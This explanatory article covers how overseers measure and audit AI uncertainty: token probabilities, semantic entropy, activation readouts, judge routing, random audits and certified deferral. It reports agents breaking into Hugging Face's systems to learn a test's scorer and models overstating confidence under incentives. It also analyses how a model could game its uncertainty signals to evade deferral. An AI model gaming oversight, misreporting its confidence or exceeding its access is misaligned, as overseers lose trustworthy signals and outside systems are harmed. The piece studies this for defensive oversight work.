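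A model can also try to work out how it is scored and still get it wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached each solution, but OpenAI had not implemented that check. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

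OpenAI has begun to measure this kind of reasoning separately. It defines *metagaming* as reasoning about how an output will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and *oversight gaming* as acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to show. GPT-6 Astra had higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol in some tests and lower rates in others. A model that made its uncertainty signal look low to pass a check would be oversight gaming. Whether it could do so depends on how the overseer computes the signal.

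### Token probabilities

The overseer records the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote. A common summary for an answer of L tokens is

(1/L) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier text)

Dividing by L prevents a long answer from looking uncertain just because it is long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.36, but the geometric mean per token is 0.71.

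The overseer reads token probabilities from the calculation that selects each word, so a model can't write them the way it writes "95% sure". To raise the probabilities of an answer, the model must actually become more likely to produce the words in that answer.

The signals of doubt that a model does not put into words can be low for ordinary reasons. A stock phrase has high token probabilities even if the claim in it is doubtful. Written reasoning can also hide doubt. If a model switches between two dates for most of its reasoning and then settles on 1912, its final answer will likely repeat 1912 with a probability close to 1, so an overseer who looks only at that answer will see no sign of doubt. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it may make the policy's wording more consistent without making its answers more accurate.

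### Agreement of repeated samples

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) popularized semantic entropy, the measure of agreement described earlier, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in one attempt and G12D in another.

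They drew ten answers to each question and used a language model to decide whether two answers implied each other and so belonged in the same group. In the simpler version of the method, the share of answers in a group c serves as its probability p(c), and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers that all name Paris would have an entropy of log 10, or 2.3 nats, instead of zero.

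Farquhar and colleagues compared how well several signals separated wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.687.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the method's scope, along with cases where a model lies to obtain a reward. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q, the chance that three further samples all repeat it is q³. That is 13% when q is 0.5 and 73% when q is 0.9.

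Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found such repetition in two current models. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each question. After they corrected the benchmark's faulty labels, 99 questions remained. DeepSeek Flash had made nine errors, and for four of those, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. The same happened for two of Sonnet 5's eight errors.

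On these questions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement did:

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated when asked again about the same answer | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The comparison puts agreement at a slight disadvantage, since three samples allow only four possible scores. There were also so few errors that a handful of questions could change the ranking. Overstating confidence brought the models no reward, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence would remain the better signal if trust depended on it.

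Of the three unstated signals, agreement is probably the easiest for a model to influence, because it depends only on the model's answers. The model could give its favoured answer every time, even though the samples come from separate runs that share no information.

An engineer can produce the same effect by accident by lowering the sampling *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. At 0.2, the probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy falls to 0.36 even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

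### Readouts of internal activations

To build a readout, researchers collect questions that the model has answered, label each answer right or wrong, and record the model's hidden state h, a long list of numbers from one of its layers. They then train a small classifier, often a logistic regression:

P(answer is right) = σ(w·h + b)

The readout depends only on where the hidden state h lies along the direction defined by the weights w. To look more certain, a model would have to shift h along w, but it has never been shown w and can't choose its activations the way it chooses words. Many changes to its internal processing would leave the readout unchanged.

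However, a readout can indicate certainty when there is good reason for doubt. The classifier used by Farquhar and colleagues became less accurate when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, possibly because it had learned features specific to the training questions. This is a serious limitation for a signal that should work on unfamiliar tasks.

Another possible cause is familiarity. In earlier interpretability work at Anthropic, the mechanism that detects whether a person or thing is familiar appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A readout based on the first mechanism could indicate certainty about a famous person even when the model had retrieved the wrong fact. If the model had learned a misconception in training, there might be no internal sign of doubt to detect.

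### Can models control their internal states?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect and influence their own activations. Lindsey found the pattern that represents a word by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. To test detection, Lindsey added a word's pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

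Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When the prompt did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows up on this test and grades separately whether a model detects an injection and whether it can identify the concept. A model that misses most of these deliberately strong signals would probably struggle to monitor its own doubt and lower it when necessary.

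A second experiment tested whether models can control their internal representations. Lindsey told the model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely its activations matched the pattern for that word. In every model tested, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. The results were similar when the prompt offered a reward for thinking about the word instead of giving an order. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text, and an overseer who read only the output would not have seen it.

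This comes closer to managing a signal, but it differs from hiding doubt in three ways. First, the prompt named the concept, whereas a model hiding doubt to keep a task would have to work out which internal state to change. Second, copying a sentence doesn't depend on thinking about aquariums, while doubt about an answer arises from the same processing that produces the answer. Third, hiding doubt means weakening a representation, which the models did poorly. Even when told not to think about a word, most represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Mentioning the word in the prompt may be enough to cause this, much as people struggle not to think of something they have been told to ignore.

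Control did not clearly improve with capability. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in the earlier, less capable models. Detection was best in the two most capable models, Opus 4 and 4.1, but otherwise was not closely related to capability.

Ji-An and colleagues, whose work Lindsey reviews, studied something more like a readout. They chose directions in a model's activation space and gave the model labelled examples in its prompt. The model learned to report where its activations lay along a direction and to shift them along it. Lindsey cautions that the shift may be a by-product of preparing to write words with a related meaning, and notes that the aquarium experiment has a similar weakness. If so, the models were controlling what they were about to say, and this changed their activations.

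OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning far better than earlier models could. But an overseer who searches this text for expressions of doubt is relying on something closer to stated confidence than to a readout of signals the model does not put into words.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give a model the same questions but vary what the prompt says will happen to its answers. One group of prompts would say that answers with a high uncertainty signal go to another system. A second would say that answers with a low signal go to another system, and a third would describe the signal but attach no consequence to it. The prompts should not tell the model to be strategic or to maximize a payoff, for the reasons given in the discussion of the Confidence Game. If the model manages its signal to keep tasks, the signal should be lower in the first group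 than in the third, and higher in the second group than in the third.

A lower uncertainty signal counts as distortion only if accuracy stays about the same. A model that tries harder when it might lose a task could become both more accurate and more certain, and the lower signal would then reflect its better accuracy. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong in each group of prompts. If 30 of the wrong answers have a signal low enough to avoid deferral when there is no consequence, and 50 do when high uncertainty means losing the task, the signal has become less useful as a warning.

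The change would also have to exceed the effect of rewording the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent wordings to ask for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the stated scores crossed a threshold of 0.8. An experimenter would need a similar baseline for each unstated signal. Even mentioning uncertainty in the prompt may change the readout from activations, so the third group's prompts have to describe the signal too.

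Measuring several signals at once would help to identify the cause. If a prompt mentions only the agreement of repeated samples, a model might raise agreement by always giving its most likely answer, while a readout of its activations might still show doubt. If the doubt in the readout fell only when the prompt mentioned the readout, that would suggest the kind of targeted control that Lindsey's experiment leaves uncertain.

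Researchers could then repeat the test after training a copy of the model with rewards only for tasks that it kept. If the copy's signal were low under all three descriptions, training would have lowered the signal regardless of what the model believes about the assessment. If the signal fell only when a high reading would make the model lose the task, that would be evidence that the model was responding to the rule.

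## What can an overseer check besides the uncertainty signal?

An overseer can check a random sample of the outputs that look certain, compare scores with exact answers or measured outcomes, and track those comparisons during training. Overseers need these checks because reviewing only uncertain outputs misses every confident error. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers and is uncertain about 10,000 of them. If 20% of the uncertain answers and 2% of the confident ones are wrong, reviewers will see 2,000 errors and miss 1,800.

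### Consulting a stronger judge only when in doubt

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried to get most of the benefit of an expensive judge at a fraction of the cost. Their reward model compares two answers and also computes an uncertainty score:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

φ is the model's internal description of the pair, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is larger in directions where the training data were sparse. The score u is therefore close to 1 for familiar pairs and grows as they become less familiar. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Otherwise, the reward model's verdict stands.

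The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the router sent 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | No pairs judged | Most uncertain pairs judged | Same number judged at random | All pairs judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

Xu and colleagues trained policies with the router, which used uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to the judge. Sending 18.3% of comparisons raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 28.1% to 29.8%, while random routing reached 28.5%. These differences are small enough that variation between training runs might explain them.

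Routing only uncertain pairs to the judge has a limit, since on RM-Bench it scored 6.2 points below judging every pair. The whole gap comes from pairs that were not routed because the reward model's uncertainty was below the threshold. On the hard subset, which tests resistance to misleading style, the gap was 13.6 points. If a reward model learned to favour a polished style from its training data, there is no reason to expect polished answers to raise its uncertainty.

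Lowering the threshold would send more of these pairs to the judge, but that helps only if the judge is right where the reward model is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with two fast classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They took each classifier's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated texts and compared them with three language-model judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

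Some of these errors may be disputable, since human raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated. Still, sending a classifier's uncertain items to one of these judges mainly lowered cost. It never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even though Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds with hindsight.

A developer can test in advance whether a second judge would add anything. The method in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small set of labelled examples to measure how much each further judge improves predictions of the labels, given the judges already chosen. It stops adding judges when no candidate reduces the squared error by more than 0.005. A judge that repeats the others' mistakes is therefore left out, however accurate it is on its own. On programs that might pass public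 tests but fail hidden ones, the method used 1.7 judges per program and was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.2% for a panel of all the judges. One of the available judges was an exact test of the code. More elaborate combinations of all the judges sometimes predicted the labels better, but they cost several times as much.

### Random audits of confident outputs

The most direct way to find confident errors is to review confident outputs at random. If a fraction p of them are wrong, the chance that n random checks include at least one error is

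1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 2%, 150 careful checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they find no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2%. Measuring the rate precisely takes more checks, since three errors in 150 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

The overseer should draw the sample of tasks to audit after the system has finished its work, so that nothing in a task can mark it as an audit. This avoids much of the trouble with staged tests, which recent models often recognize. A model may still know what share of its work someone will check, and that share affects whether it benefits from overstating its confidence.

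The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the chance of finding at least one error in 150 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and the overseer needs about 300 checks to get back to 95%. The table shows how the work grows as errors become rarer, assuming 15 minutes per check.

| Share of confident outputs that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks if the reviewer catches half | Hours with a perfect reviewer |
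|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 300 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 7,500 |

A reviewer who shares the error will never find it, however large the sample. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that a second language model often shares the first model's errors. People can be fooled too, so the best audits use evidence that doesn't depend on how an output reads, such as running the code or waiting to see whether a forecast came true. False alarms also add work. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs would flag about seven of them in a sample of 150, alongside the three real errors, and someone would have to recheck all ten.

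Random audits are a poor defence against rare but grave errors. If ten outputs in 100,000 would cause serious damage, 150 random checks have only a 1.5% chance of including one. An overseer can do better by concentrating checks where such errors are likely. Suppose all ten are among 1,000 commands that delete data. Checking 150 of those commands would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one, and checking all 1,000 would find all ten. However, the overseer must have identified the dangerous category beforehand.

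### When good scores lead to bad choices

An audit also has to measure the right thing. Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over many prompts and answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this method can make a judge look far more useful than it is.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the selector kept the highest-scoring one. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but its choices achieved only 21.0% of a perfect selector's improvement over random choice.

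Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had low reference scores for all four answers, and the judge tended to score all four low too. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help a selector, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time.

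Asking the model to compare answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% when GPT-5 chose between two answers, but lowered it from 26.2% to 12.3% when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers to each of 100 prompts. An audit of a best-of-four system should therefore use sets of four answers from that system, and the reviewer has to see the rejected answers as well as the chosen one.

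Landesberg also tested whether the judge's uncertainty could identify the prompts where a reference label would help most. On 500 prompts, labelling the quarter with the smallest gap between the judge's top two scores captured 5% of the possible gain over random labelling. The top scores nearly always tied, so the gap provided almost no information. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval and labelling the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain.

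Even an accurate estimate of the chance of error would not be enough, because the value of a check is

chance that the judge is wrong × loss if it is wrong

A 5% chance of losing 0.4 points of quality has the same expected loss as a 20% chance of losing 0.1. In the full set of prompts, the judge was right slightly more often when the gap was large, but its mistakes there tended to lose more quality, so the expected loss was about the same as when the gap was small.

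Random labelling gave a good estimate of how well the judge selects. Labels for a random 10% of the prompts gave 23.2% (95% interval 17.3 to 29.1), close to the 21.0% from the full set. Favouring prompts with small gaps for labelling made the estimates noisier, doubling their variance when half the prompts had labels.

### An audit with two outside checks

An overseer might also want to measure how much error the members of an ensemble share, which can't be measured from their scores alone. One way to estimate it is to subtract an outside judge's score from the ensemble's mean score, but this counts any noise in the judge's score as shared error.

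Afrin and Shihab remove this artefact with a second check. They measure the ensemble's error against each check separately and multiply the results. If the mean's true error is ē and the errors of the two checks are η₁ and η₂, the product is

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If the three errors are independent and each averages zero, the last three terms also average zero, so the product averages Var(ē). In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, estimates from a single noisy check went as high as 1.626, while estimates from two checks stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

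Independent errors are hard to achieve outside a simulation. If the two checks make the same mistakes, η₁η₂ no longer averages zero and the shared error looks too large. If both also make the ensemble's mistakes, those mistakes cancel in the subtraction and the audit misses them, which is more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible checks. Their scores correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two checks that tracked the same quality with independent errors could not correlate negatively.

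The researchers also developed a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much the ensemble overrates the answer that a search selects. They use the two checks to estimate the variance of the ensemble's error from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and add a safety margin because the sample is limited. They then use the variance to calculate a limit on the largest error in a search.

They tried this on math problems, where one of the checks was the known correct answer and so had no error. With 80 pairs, the median variance estimate was 0.017 and the safety margin was about 0.61. The resulting limit was never lower than the largest overstatement the scoring scale allowed, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so bringing it down to 0.017 would take (0.61/0.017)² ≈ 1,300 times as many pairs, or about 100,000.

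More pairs might still not be enough, because the limit includes a second term that allows for rare large errors. With scores between 0 and 1, a search of 32 answers and a 2.5% chance of failure, that term alone is about 4.8, which is more than the maximum possible overstatement of 2. The paper's tighter version gives about 2.9 even if the variance is known to be 0.017. The certificate also applies only to a search with a fixed distribution of answers, so it doesn't cover a policy that keeps training against the ensemble.

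### Certified deferral

A more practical guarantee limits the error rate of the answers a model gives without review. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, uses 200 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the questions the model would have answered without review, n, and the errors among them, k. It then calculates the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If this bound is below the permitted error rate, the procedure certifies the threshold with 95% confidence.

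Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the procedure divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a model that makes 16 errors on 200 questions, a rate of 8%, gets an upper bound of about 15%. It would qualify under a 20% limit but not a 10% limit.

Shen tested eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. With a 20% limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task received a certified threshold:

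| Model and questions | Share answered without review | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model received a threshold with a 10% limit. Gemma3-12B was right on 89.2% of the science test questions but received no threshold even with a 20% limit, probably because it made a few more errors on the 200 labelled questions. As with the brain scans, rescaling the stated confidence would not help, because even the best models' scores ranked right answers above wrong ones only about 65% of the time.

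This guarantee covers confident errors, since the labelled questions include some that the model got wrong with high confidence. But it assumes that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones and that the model behaves the same way on them. Retraining the model breaks that assumption, and a change in its incentives can too. In the Confidence Game, the error rate among answers with at least 90% stated confidence rose from 13.2% to 26.0% once a fee depended on the user's trust. A certificate that this rate was below 20% could therefore have been correct until the fee was introduced.

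Random audits can reveal such a change. Among 150 confident answers, an overseer would expect about 20 errors at the first rate and 39 at the second. The overseer could then withdraw the certificate and repeat the procedure with fresh labels.

### Deciding when to stop training

The proxy reward can't show when to stop training, because in overoptimization it keeps rising while quality falls. A developer can instead test the policy every few hundred steps on held-out tasks with known answers, saving a copy each time. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the developer stops training and returns to the best saved copy. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, the policy learned to reassure its evaluators about wrong solutions, and a test of this kind would have shown accuracy collapsing while the reward was still rising.

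A drop in a model's score between tests can be due to chance. At 80% accuracy on 400 independent tasks, each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the difference between two scores from separate sets of tasks has a standard error of 2.8 points. A drop of about 5.5 points would be fairly clear evidence of a decline. Using the same tasks for every test usually reduces the noise in the difference. But a rule with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 tests would produce more than one false alarm on average, so the developer should confirm a drop on new tasks before acting on it. The highest-scoring of 50 saved copies also needs a test on new tasks, because luck probably raised its score.

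The harm from stopping late depends on how quickly quality falls. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, going 20% past the best value of d loses only 4% of the peak gain, and going 50% past it loses 25%. Rentschler and Roberts saw a much sharper drop in reinforcement learning, so infrequent tests could miss the best point by a wide margin.

The test also has to differ in kind from the reward model, because another learned judge can share the reward model's errors, as GPT-4.1 did in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments. Checking responses against exact answers avoids this problem but works only for some tasks. A policy could stay accurate at math while its advice grew longer and less useful, so developers also need fresh human ratings of open-ended answers and simple measures of length and formatting.

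The developer should keep these results out of the reward. Otherwise, the policy will start to optimize the held-out score too, and a rise in that score will no longer be independent evidence that the policy has improved.
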